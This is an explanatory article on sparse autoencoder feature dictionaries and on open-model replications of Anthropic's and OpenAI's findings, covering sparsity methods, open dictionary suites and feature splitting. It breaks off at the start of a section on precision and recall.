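# Open-model replications of feature phenomena first reported in proprietary language models

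## Feature dictionaries, the closed-model reports and the open tools for checking them

A feature dictionary is a large set of directions, called features, that researchers learn from a neural network's internal activity to break it into parts a person can describe. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, built dictionaries for their own language models. They reported that some features respond to one concept in many languages, that some concepts split into finer ones as the dictionary grows, and that amplifying some features changes what the model writes. Outsiders could not repeat the measurements because only the developers had the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Since then, several groups have published dictionaries for open models, whose weights anyone can download, and researchers have used them to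 look for the same patterns.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. Every block produces a list of numbers at each token, called activations. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in *n*-dimensional space, which is why interpretability researchers talk about directions.

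The residual stream is the list of numbers that connects a model's layers. It starts as a vector for the token, and each block computes something from it and adds the result back in. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with open weights, the list is 768 numbers long. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes the residual stream as "the bottleneck by which the previous layers communicate with all later layers". Any one MLP contributes only a small part of the total, so a poor copy of its output does limited damage, but even a small error in a copy of the residual stream can disrupt the model's predictions. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 both describe the residual stream, so they are harder to get right than dictionaries for MLP outputs.

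### Superposition

A neuron, a single entry in an MLP's list of activations, is a poor unit to study because many neurons respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Their suggested explanation is superposition. It builds on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the distance along that direction gives the concept's strength. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

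A short calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the activation vector is a sum of features, $x=\sum_j f_j d_j$, where each $d_j$ is a direction of length one and $f_j$ is the strength of that feature. To read off feature *i*, take the dot product with its direction:

$$d_i\cdot x = f_i+\sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. Two random directions in *n* dimensions have a dot product of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.036 when *n* is 768. If *k* other features are active at the same strength, and their contributions have random signs, the interference is about $\sqrt{k/n}$ of the signal. That is a fifth of the signal with 30 active features, and as large as the signal with 768. So a model can hold far more directions than dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once, and most concepts, such as suspension bridges or Korean grammar,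 come up in few sentences.

Anthropic's team first hoped to train models whose neurons each responded to a single feature, but gave this up for a reason Bricken and colleagues illustrate with an example. A neuron either fires or stays silent, and there are four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on both, even without superposition. For this reason, the team left the model as it was and decomposed its activations after training.

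Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether the resulting features are really parts of the model or just a convenient description of it, but they thought that finding similar features in separately trained models suggested the features are really parts of the model. This is one reason replication matters so much in this field. A feature found only in one company's dictionary of its own model could be an accident of that dictionary or that model.

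### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the packed vector and tries to recover the short list of directions that went into it. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* of *n* numbers into *M* latent activations, with *M* usually much larger than *n*. The decoder then rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum of *M* learned directions:

$$f(x)=\sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

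$$\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training sets the two matrices *W* and the two lists of constants *b*. The function σ turns most latents off. The direction $d_i$ of latent *i* is a column of the decoder matrix, and $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that direction in the sum. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(f)$$

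The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second, *S*, increases as the latents are used more, and the coefficient λ sets how heavily *S* is weighted against the error. The loss has no term for concepts, so researchers interpret a latent after training by looking at the passages on which it fires and at what happens when they change its value.

The early Anthropic papers call each of these *M* units a feature. Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent", to distinguish what the autoencoder learned from the concept that the language model may or may not represent. The distinction is useful when two dictionaries for the same model differ, since the model's own features are the same in both cases.

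Recovering a long sparse vector from a short dense one is called compressed sensing, and solving it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known. Bricken and colleagues tried several algorithms stronger than the sparse autoencoder but chose the autoencoder, partly because a very strong algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot read. A sparse autoencoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

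### ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK and JumpReLU

Published dictionaries differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents, L0, small. For example, four latents might have the values 5, 0.4, 0.3 and −2 before σ is applied.

**ReLU with an L1 penalty.** The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, leaving 5, 0.4 and 0.3. To discourage the small leftovers, the loss includes a penalty on the sum of the activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, used this form:

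$$S(f)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2$$

The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

The L1 penalty also makes activations too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. For a single latent with a direction of length one, a correct value of *a* and an activation of *f*, training minimises $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$. The minimum lies at $f=a-\lambda/2$, so every active latent comes out too small by the same amount. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) checked this on trained dictionaries in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI paper on GPT-4. They kept the same latents active and searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU dictionaries, the values went up on average.

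In **TopK** dictionaries, Gao and colleagues keep the *k* largest latents and set the rest to zero. With *k* = 2, the example becomes 5 and 0.4. The loss is only the squared error, so there is no penalty to tune, and the researcher sets L0 directly. In the refinement test, the TopK values showed no upward drift. At equal L0, TopK dictionaries also reconstructed activations better than ReLU ones, and the advantage grew with scale. But every token gets exactly *k* latents regardless of its complexity, which Gao and colleagues call "likely suboptimal".

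**JumpReLU.** Each latent has a learned threshold θ. Values above it pass unchanged and values below it become zero, so with a threshold of 1 only the 5 survives:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=z\cdot H(z-\theta)$$

Here *H* is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. The penalty counts active latents, $S(f)=\lVert f\rVert_0$. For the single latent above, training now minimises $(a-f)^2$ plus a fixed penalty of λ if *f* is not zero. The best choice is $f=a$ when $a^2$ exceeds λ and zero otherwise, so there is no shrinkage. The number of active latents can also vary from token to token. Because the count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient for training to follow. Lieberum and colleagues use a straight-through estimator to approximate one.

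Values of the coefficient λ can't be compared directly between set-ups that scale activations differently. Templeton and colleagues used a value of 5 on activations scaled so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. Lieberum and colleagues scaled theirs to an average squared length of one, and Gao and colleagues scaled each vector individually to length one. Anyone comparing an open dictionary with a closed one therefore has to use L0 and reconstruction quality.

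### Judging a dictionary

Bricken and colleagues considered a decomposition good if people could understand (1) when each feature is active and (2) what it does to later layers, and if (3) the features together accounted for a good share of what the layer does. The third criterion is the easiest to measure, but the result depends heavily on the metric.

One common measure is the share of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the copy's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Another is how much worse the running model predicts text when the copy replaces the real activations. On this second measure, Gao and colleagues' largest GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a baseline with the activations set to zero. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any copy scores well by comparison. They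 preferred to estimate how much training compute a language model would need to predict text as well as GPT-4 does with the dictionary inserted. For the same dictionary, this was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of dictionary quality, comparable to test loss in ordinary machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no consensus on a reliable metric, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues repeated this in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). So when an open dictionary fails to show something Anthropic reported, researchers have no agreed score they can use to rule out a poor dictionary as the cause.

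### What Anthropic and OpenAI did, and what they kept back

The 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues is the most transparent of the closed reports. Anthropic trained the model, a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP, on 100 billion tokens of The Pile, a text collection for language-model research. The team then trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples of the MLP's activations, and did most of its detailed analysis on one with 4,096 latents. It published browsable pages for every feature in 90 dictionaries. Anthropic did not release the model, but it is small enough that an outsider can train a very similar one from the description.

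Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model, released in March 2024. They worked on the fine-tuned version that customers were using and took residual-stream activations from the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than the MLP layer, and so takes less compute to work with, and because they hoped to lessen the problem of features that a model spreads over several layers. They trained three dictionaries with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, usually shortened to 1M, 4M and 34M. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

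Templeton and colleagues left out many details and acknowledged some of the omissions. They write that because Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", they did not report the model's size, left units off certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer. They refer to "the middle layer", but readers cannot work out its number without knowing how many layers the model has. Their description of the set-up does not name the text corpus or give the number of tokens used to train the dictionaries. Anthropic let readers browse examples of features but did not release the weights of the model or the dictionaries.

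The paper that Templeton and colleagues published on the web in May 2024 appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. The new version adds an abstract, which states that the set of features is incomplete and that the team lacks "rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations". The account of the set-up still has the same omissions, so little has changed for anyone hoping to replicate the work.

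OpenAI's report followed Anthropic's by about two weeks. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They chose a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, which was late enough to have many features but, they reasoned, not so late that it would specialise in predicting the next token. They used a context length of only 64 tokens, which they concede may be too short "to exhibit the most interesting behaviors of GPT-4". They also lacked the compute to train the dictionary to convergence.

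The paper does not disclose GPT-4's size, its layer count or the text used to produce the activations, and its main scaling plot gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI announced the release of its code, a full set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, and a viewer for browsing features of both models. Outsiders can look at GPT-4's features on example texts but cannot run the dictionary on their own text, which rules out nearly every test that needs a controlled prompt. OpenAI also wrote that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features, compared with the 16 million in its GPT-4 dictionary.

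### The open suites

The GPT-2 dictionaries were the first open counterpart released by one of the two companies. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts browsable dictionaries, lists versions with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents on its page *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*. Two entries, *2-MLP_32K-OAI* and *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI*, give the exact widths as 32,768 and 131,072. Both list TopK activation, the same 64-token context as for GPT-4, and OpenWebText as the dataset.

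Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, was the first large effort. Lieberum and colleagues objected that work on modern models had mostly covered a single layer, often of a proprietary model. They set out to cover every layer and sublayer of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, plus three layers of the largest Gemma 2 model. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries, or more than 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. Training them took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes. Few university groups could do this, so much of what outsiders know about features in mid-sized models comes from this one set of training runs.

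*Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths. The dictionaries at one of the four sites are transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, covered larger models but fewer layers. Its January 2025 announcement, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, describes one dictionary per model, trained with a method based on Anthropic's April 2024 recipe. The announcement gives L0 (91 for the smaller model, 121 for the larger) but not the widths. Neuronpedia has a page for latent number 65,498 of the 70B dictionary, which suggests a width of 65,536, the next power of two. Goodfire reported removing about 30% of the features for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B, counting harmful and dead features together. This filtering makes the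 dictionaries poorly suited to checking what Anthropic reported about features for dangerous content.

Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues, extends this work to the Gemma 3 models, at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team kept JumpReLU but replaced the penalty on the number of active latents (L0) with one that pushes L0 towards a chosen target, and added a second penalty on latents that fire too often. The suite also includes crosscoders, which cover several layers at once, and, for the two smallest models, cross-layer transcoders of the kind Anthropic uses to trace computations. For some settings, the team trained the same dictionary from different random seeds, so outsiders can check how much a result depends on the seed. Qwen-Scope is a comparable suite for Alibaba's Qwen models.

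| Suite | Model | Layers | Widths | Sparsity method | Training data and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 release, Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | All | 33K, 131K | TopK | OpenWebText |
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | All 26; 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19 | 16K and 66K throughout; 16K to 1M at layer 12 | JumpReLU | Text like Gemma 1's pretraining data; 4B to 16B tokens |
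| The same | Gemma 2 9B | All 42; 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31 | 16K and 131K throughout; 16K to 1M at layer 20 | JumpReLU | As above |
| The same | Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22 and 34 | 131K | JumpReLU | As above; 8B tokens |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | 32K, 128K | TopK | SlimPajama |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | Not in the announcement | Based on Anthropic's ReLU and L1 recipe | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
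| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | Probably 66K | Based on Anthropic's ReLU and L1 recipe | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All; 1M at four depths | 16K and 256K throughout; 16K to 1M at four depths | JumpReLU with a target L0 | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data, then chats for the chat versions |

Gemma Scope is also only partly open, because Google has not published the pretraining text of its Gemma models. Outsiders can download a Gemma Scope dictionary and run it on any text, but they cannot retrain it on the same data.

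### How far apart the two sides are

The widest open dictionaries in the table have 1,048,576 latents, the same width as the smallest of Anthropic's three Sonnet dictionaries (1M, 4M and 34M). The 34M dictionary is 32 times as wide, and OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary is about 16 times as wide. The 32-fold ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because about 65% of the latents in the 34M dictionary never fired in Anthropic's check, leaving around 12 million that did.

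Neither company has disclosed the size of its models. The open releases don't pair the largest models with the widest dictionaries. Llama 3.3 70B is the largest model in the table and has one of the narrower dictionaries, while dictionaries with a million latents are available only for models of up to 27 billion parameters, and only at a few layers of each. But Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error at a fixed *k*. A million latents may therefore give a lower error on Gemma than on Sonnet, though the difference can't be estimated without knowing Sonnet's size.

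The depth of the closed-model dictionaries is easier to match. Gemma Scope includes dictionaries at layer 12 of 26 and layer 20 of 42, both close in relative depth to the middle layer used for Sonnet. McDougall and colleagues placed their widest dictionaries 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model, and the last of these is near the five-sixths depth that OpenAI used.

Fine-tuning is a less obvious mismatch. Anthropic studied a model fine-tuned as an assistant, while Llama Scope and most of Gemma Scope describe base models, which have only learned to continue text. This may hardly matter for claims about grammar or place names, but it could matter a lot for claims about sycophancy or deception. The closer comparisons are the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B (three layers), the chat versions in Gemma Scope 2, and Goodfire's 70B dictionary, trained on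 activations from the instruction-tuned Llama.

### Three kinds of replication

Researchers use the word "replication" for at least three activities, and they support different conclusions.

The most common kind of replication applies the same method to another model. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on Llama or Gemma, for example, and find interpretable latents. This is evidence that the method works outside the company that developed it, but only indirect evidence about any specific result the company reported. In the OpenAI paper, Gao and colleagues used one method on both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. They state that the results they present were either qualitatively similar on the two models or came from only one of them. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between open and closed models, although OpenAI built both.

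A direct replication repeats an experiment with the same procedure and measure on a different model. McDougall and colleagues did this for a comparison from Anthropic's work on tracing computations. They built graphs of the latents that contribute to a prediction, once with cross-layer transcoders and once with single-layer ones, and used Anthropic's measure of influence to count how many latents were needed to account for a given share of the effect. In Gemma 3 1B, the cross-layer version needed fewer, as Anthropic had found. A success like this is good evidence that the result generalizes, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model, the dictionary and usually the sparsity method all differ from the original.

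A replication can also test the same claim with a different measure. Templeton and colleagues argued that selected Sonnet features were specific to their concepts by having Claude 3 Opus rate passages from 0 to 3 for how well they fit a description. To test the interpretability of latents, McDougall and colleagues had a model write an explanation of a latent and then pick out, from a shuffled list, the passages on which the latent fired. A vague description can earn a good rating on the passages where a latent fires and still fail this test, because it also fits passages where the latent does not fire. A new test can therefore overturn a claim that a direct replication would have confirmed. It can also miss a real effect if the new measure captures something outside the original claim.

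## Feature splitting: what wider dictionaries do to a concept

A concept with one latent in a narrow dictionary often has several in a wider one. Anthropic's researchers call this feature splitting, and Templeton and colleagues illustrate it with San Francisco. Their 1M dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has one latent for the city, the 4M dictionary has two, and the 34M dictionary has eleven. The new latents have directions similar to the old one's but respond to more specific things.

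Some concepts appeared only in the wider dictionaries. Near the San Francisco latents, the 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes, while none of the nearest latents in the 1M dictionary seemed related to earthquakes. The 1M dictionary may still represent some of this information through combinations of latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

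Anthropic first described feature splitting in its 2023 study of a one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents that fire on base64, which encodes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They found one such latent in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The split between letters and digits matches a difference in what the model predicts. After a single digit, another digit is unlikely because the tokenizer would have merged the two into one token.

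Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return "some idealized set of features", and that narrower dictionaries summarize this set. If so, splitting should stop once a dictionary has a latent for each of the model's features. Studies of open models provide evidence on both feature splitting and this conjecture.

### Why sparsity favours splitting

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that splitting could reflect structure in the model, or could occur only because it improves the dictionary's score on its training objective.

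Suppose a model represents every mention of San Francisco as the sum of two directions of length one, at right angles to each other. One direction stands for the city, and the other for one of three equally common landmarks. Three possible dictionaries compare as follows, leaving out the constants and the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes:

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per mention | Sum of activations | Squared error |
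|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for San Francisco in general | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| One for the city and one for each landmark | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One for each landmark, with the city's direction included | 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The second dictionary matches the model exactly, but the third reconstructs the activations just as well with half as many active latents. Each of its latents points halfway between the city's direction and a landmark's, so one activation of √2 replaces two activations of 1. All three sparsity methods favour this dictionary. The L1 penalty falls from 2λ to √2λ, the JumpReLU penalty falls from 2λ to λ, and TopK frees a place for another latent. Yet this dictionary has no latent for San Francisco, even though the model in the example has a direction for it. So when a general latent disappears from a wider dictionary, the model may still represent the general concept.

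The same arithmetic applies to unrelated properties. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one needs to be active. Ten colours and ten shapes would require 20 latents for the individual properties or 100 for the combinations, so a dictionary needs a lot of spare width before it can include many combinations.

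*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a more general result for dictionaries with an L1 penalty. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when some other latent is also firing. Such a dictionary therefore can't contain both a latent for labradors and a latent for all dogs, whatever the angle between their directions. Either the dog latent splits into latents for individual breeds, or it stops firing on labradors, which is absorption.

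Dorrell also considers dictionaries of unlimited width. If a token activates two latents with different directions, their activations add up to more than the length of the combined vector. A new latent pointing along that vector would reconstruct it equally well at a lower penalty. With enough width, the best dictionary therefore has a separate latent for each data point, except that points on the same ray from the dictionary's constant can share one. This counts against the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues, because although an unlimited dictionary would have an ideal set of latents, the set would just list the training data.

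Dorrell tested the condition on a sparse autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 of its more active latents, or about 14 million pairs, none broke the condition on the training dataset, but some did on French Wikipedia. In one such pair, a latent for French loan words, which rarely fires on English text, fired widely, including every time a latent for words like "as" fired. So two latents can look like siblings on one kind of text and like parent and child on another.

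The theory describes the best possible dictionary, but training may not find it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, some nested inside others. None recovered all the true features or merged the nested ones as the best possible dictionary would. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but used about ten times as many active latents as there were active features.

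Splitting can also stop. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports experiments on small networks trained on a task with a limited number of meaningful features. As the dictionaries got wider, the number of features they found levelled off, provided the L1 coefficient was at least 0.1. With a coefficient of 0.01, the number kept rising at every width tested. Dorrell's theory allows for a plateau, since an extra latent can't lower the loss once every reconstruction error is small compared with the penalty. The stopping point therefore depends on the L1 coefficient, which the researcher chooses, so a plateau alone is weak evidence that a dictionary has reached the model's basic features.

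### Comparing widths in Llama and Gemma

*Llama Scope* compares dictionaries of two widths at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. The narrow one has about 32,000 latents, eight times the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and the wide one has 32 times that number of dimensions. The researchers started from a latent in the narrow dictionary that fires on historical events that harmed humanity. They took the 24 most similar latents from the wide dictionary, along with six from the narrow one and six from a ReLU dictionary of the same width as the narrow one.

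GPT-4o's descriptions of all 36 latents in the cluster shared a theme of threats to humanity, with smaller groups for large wars, climate change, pandemics and financial crises. The least similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.28, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The researchers also drew as many random directions as each dictionary has latents, and the closest pair had a similarity of 0.09 at the narrow width and 0.10 at the wide one. This rules out chance, but it is a weak test because real activations do not spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, so even unrelated latents may be closer than random directions are.

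One latent in the wide dictionary fires only on Brexit, and the most similar latent in the narrower dictionaries is a general one for historical movements. *Llama Scope* takes this as a sign that wider dictionaries learn entirely new features. I find the example ambiguous, because splitting would also produce a specific latent in place of a general one. The case study also covers only one latent at one layer.

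Google DeepMind trained a series of Gemma Scope dictionaries specifically to study splitting. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the team doubled the width five times, from about 16,000 latents to about 524,000, with matching sparsity penalties. The team wanted to help researchers find out whether the extra latents capture new concepts or frequent combinations of old ones.

The team's own measurements do not show whether the extra latents in wider dictionaries were new or split. Wider dictionaries gave better reconstructions at the same L0, and most of their latents fired less often, but both would happen in either case. The drop in firing frequency is largely arithmetic, since the average frequency is L0 divided by the width. With an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on one token in about 330 in the narrowest dictionary and one in about 10,500 in the widest. The team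 did not trace individual concepts from one width to the next, and listed a better understanding of splitting as an open problem.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the conjecture. They ask whether sparse autoencoders find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set whose members cannot be broken down further. To test completeness, they develop a method called stitching, which moves latents from a wide dictionary into a narrow one for the same activations.

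If adding a latent lowers the narrow dictionary's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the narrow dictionary lacked, and the researchers call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the dictionary now represents the same information twice. The researchers call this a reconstruction latent, and it can replace similar latents in the narrow dictionary.

Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sort the wider dictionary's latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the narrow dictionary. For GPT-2 small, latents below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and they classify these as novel. They then link the remaining latents to their close matches in the narrow dictionary and swap each linked group as a whole.

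The team trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the 768-latent dictionary. Adding these novel latents to the narrow dictionary cut its squared error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match in the narrow dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent fires, error was higher than on other tokens by 0.59 for the narrow dictionary and 0.29 for the wide one. Differences between training runs probably explain few of the novel latents, because 94% of latents had a close match when the team compared dictionaries of equal width.

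This supports Anthropic's earthquake observation, since narrow dictionaries do miss some concepts. But most of the latents in the wider dictionary were not novel. Swapping them in almost always lowered L0, as we would expect from the San Francisco example. Some were similar to several latents in the narrow dictionary, which suggests that latents combine as well as split. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in their one-layer model, where latents could both split and merge from one width to the next.

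The method also worked on two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents, but only after the researchers lowered the similarity threshold from 0.7 to 0.4. A latent with a similarity of 0.5 therefore counts as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma, so the share of novel latents can't be compared directly between the two models. Stitching would be a better test of the Brexit latent than its description, because it would show whether adding the latent to the narrow dictionary lowers the error.

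### A dictionary trained on a dictionary

To test whether latents can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder. The meta-SAE learned to rebuild each direction from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents".

The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Overall, the meta-latents explained 55.47% of the variance in the original directions.

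To check whether the breakdowns made sense, the team also gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for a given latent and asked which of five latents they best matched. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 latents. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with their closest matches from an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Many of the specific latents in a wide dictionary are therefore, at least in part, combinations of general latents that a narrow dictionary already has.

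I find this convincing evidence that wide dictionaries don't consist of indivisible units, although almost half the variance remains unexplained. The breakdown also describes the directions of the latents, so the model may still use "Einstein" as a single unit in its computations even if that latent's direction is close to a sum of others. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

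### Building the hierarchy into training

Some researchers have tried to keep general latents alive by changing the training objective. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The first group of latents has to reconstruct the activations on its own, then the first and second groups together, and so on up to the full width. The loss adds up the errors at all these widths:

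$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert x-\hat{x}_{m}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of widths. (The full loss has another term to prevent dead latents.)

Suppose the first group in the San Francisco example has room for one latent. A general San Francisco latent leaves an average squared error of 0.67. A latent that combines one landmark's direction with the city's leaves no error on that landmark but 1.5 on each of the other two, for an average of 1. The first term of the loss is therefore lower with the general latent, and later groups can add latents for the landmarks without replacing it.

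Bussmann and colleagues tested a Matryoshka dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with five nested widths from 2,048 to 65,536. They measured splitting by counting how many latents it takes to identify a word's first letter. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary needed one latent per letter on average, while a standard dictionary needed three. The standard dictionary used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens. Absorption was also sharply lower in the Matryoshka dictionary. However, it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the standard dictionary, and took about 50% longer to train.

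The nested dictionaries also contained fewer combinations. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the directions of a Matryoshka dictionary, compared with 55% for a standard one. But 42% is still high for features that are meant to be basic. Part of the original 55% may therefore come from something other than the pressure to save active latents, such as real similarities between concepts in the model.

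Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of wide dictionaries come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental. I think their results support this for the loss of general latents, but less so for the search for basic units. The researcher sets the number of levels and their widths in advance, and these choices affect the result. With three levels, the dictionary behaved more like a standard one. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but the model's predictions worsened much more when the reconstruction replaced its activations. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

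*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) makes the hierarchy explicit by assigning latents to parents and allowing a child to be active only when its parent is. During training, it periodically moves dead child latents to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly. On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, tree-structured and Matryoshka dictionaries performed similarly on splitting and absorption, and both did much better than a TopK dictionary.

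Cao and colleagues also show that firing patterns alone do not reliably identify which concepts belong together. One latent in their dictionary responds mainly to time words such as "today" and "morning". By the usual overlap test, its children include a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent fires weakly on those words. A latent that fires on a large share of all tokens counts as a parent of almost any other latent under this test. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to line up with the child's concept, but some pairs in their tree fail this second test, and the tree's rigid structure leaves many latents dead.

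These methods reduce splitting on the benchmark but don't eliminate it, and the benchmark covers only the first letters of words. A concept still gains more specific latents as the dictionary grows. Their main effect is to keep the general latent alongside the specific ones, so a researcher looking for San Francisco has a better chance of finding a single latent for the whole city.

Anthropic's basic observation has replicated well. Wider dictionaries for open models split general latents into specific ones and capture concepts that narrower dictionaries miss, although the dictionaries in the stitching experiments are far smaller than Sonnet's, which has 34 million latents. Open-model work has not confirmed the conjecture that this process converges on a basic set of features, and both the theory and the meta-SAE results are evidence against it.

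## Whether a feature fires on its concept and only on it

A dictionary latent labelled "San Francisco" can be an unreliable detector of the city, because it may also fire on text about other cities or miss some mentions of San Francisco. Researchers usually choose a label by reading the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, which does little to expose either kind of error.

### Precision and recall

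Precision is the share of a latent's firings in which the concept is present. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct firings}}{\text{all firings}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct firings}}{\text{all occurrences of the concept}}$$

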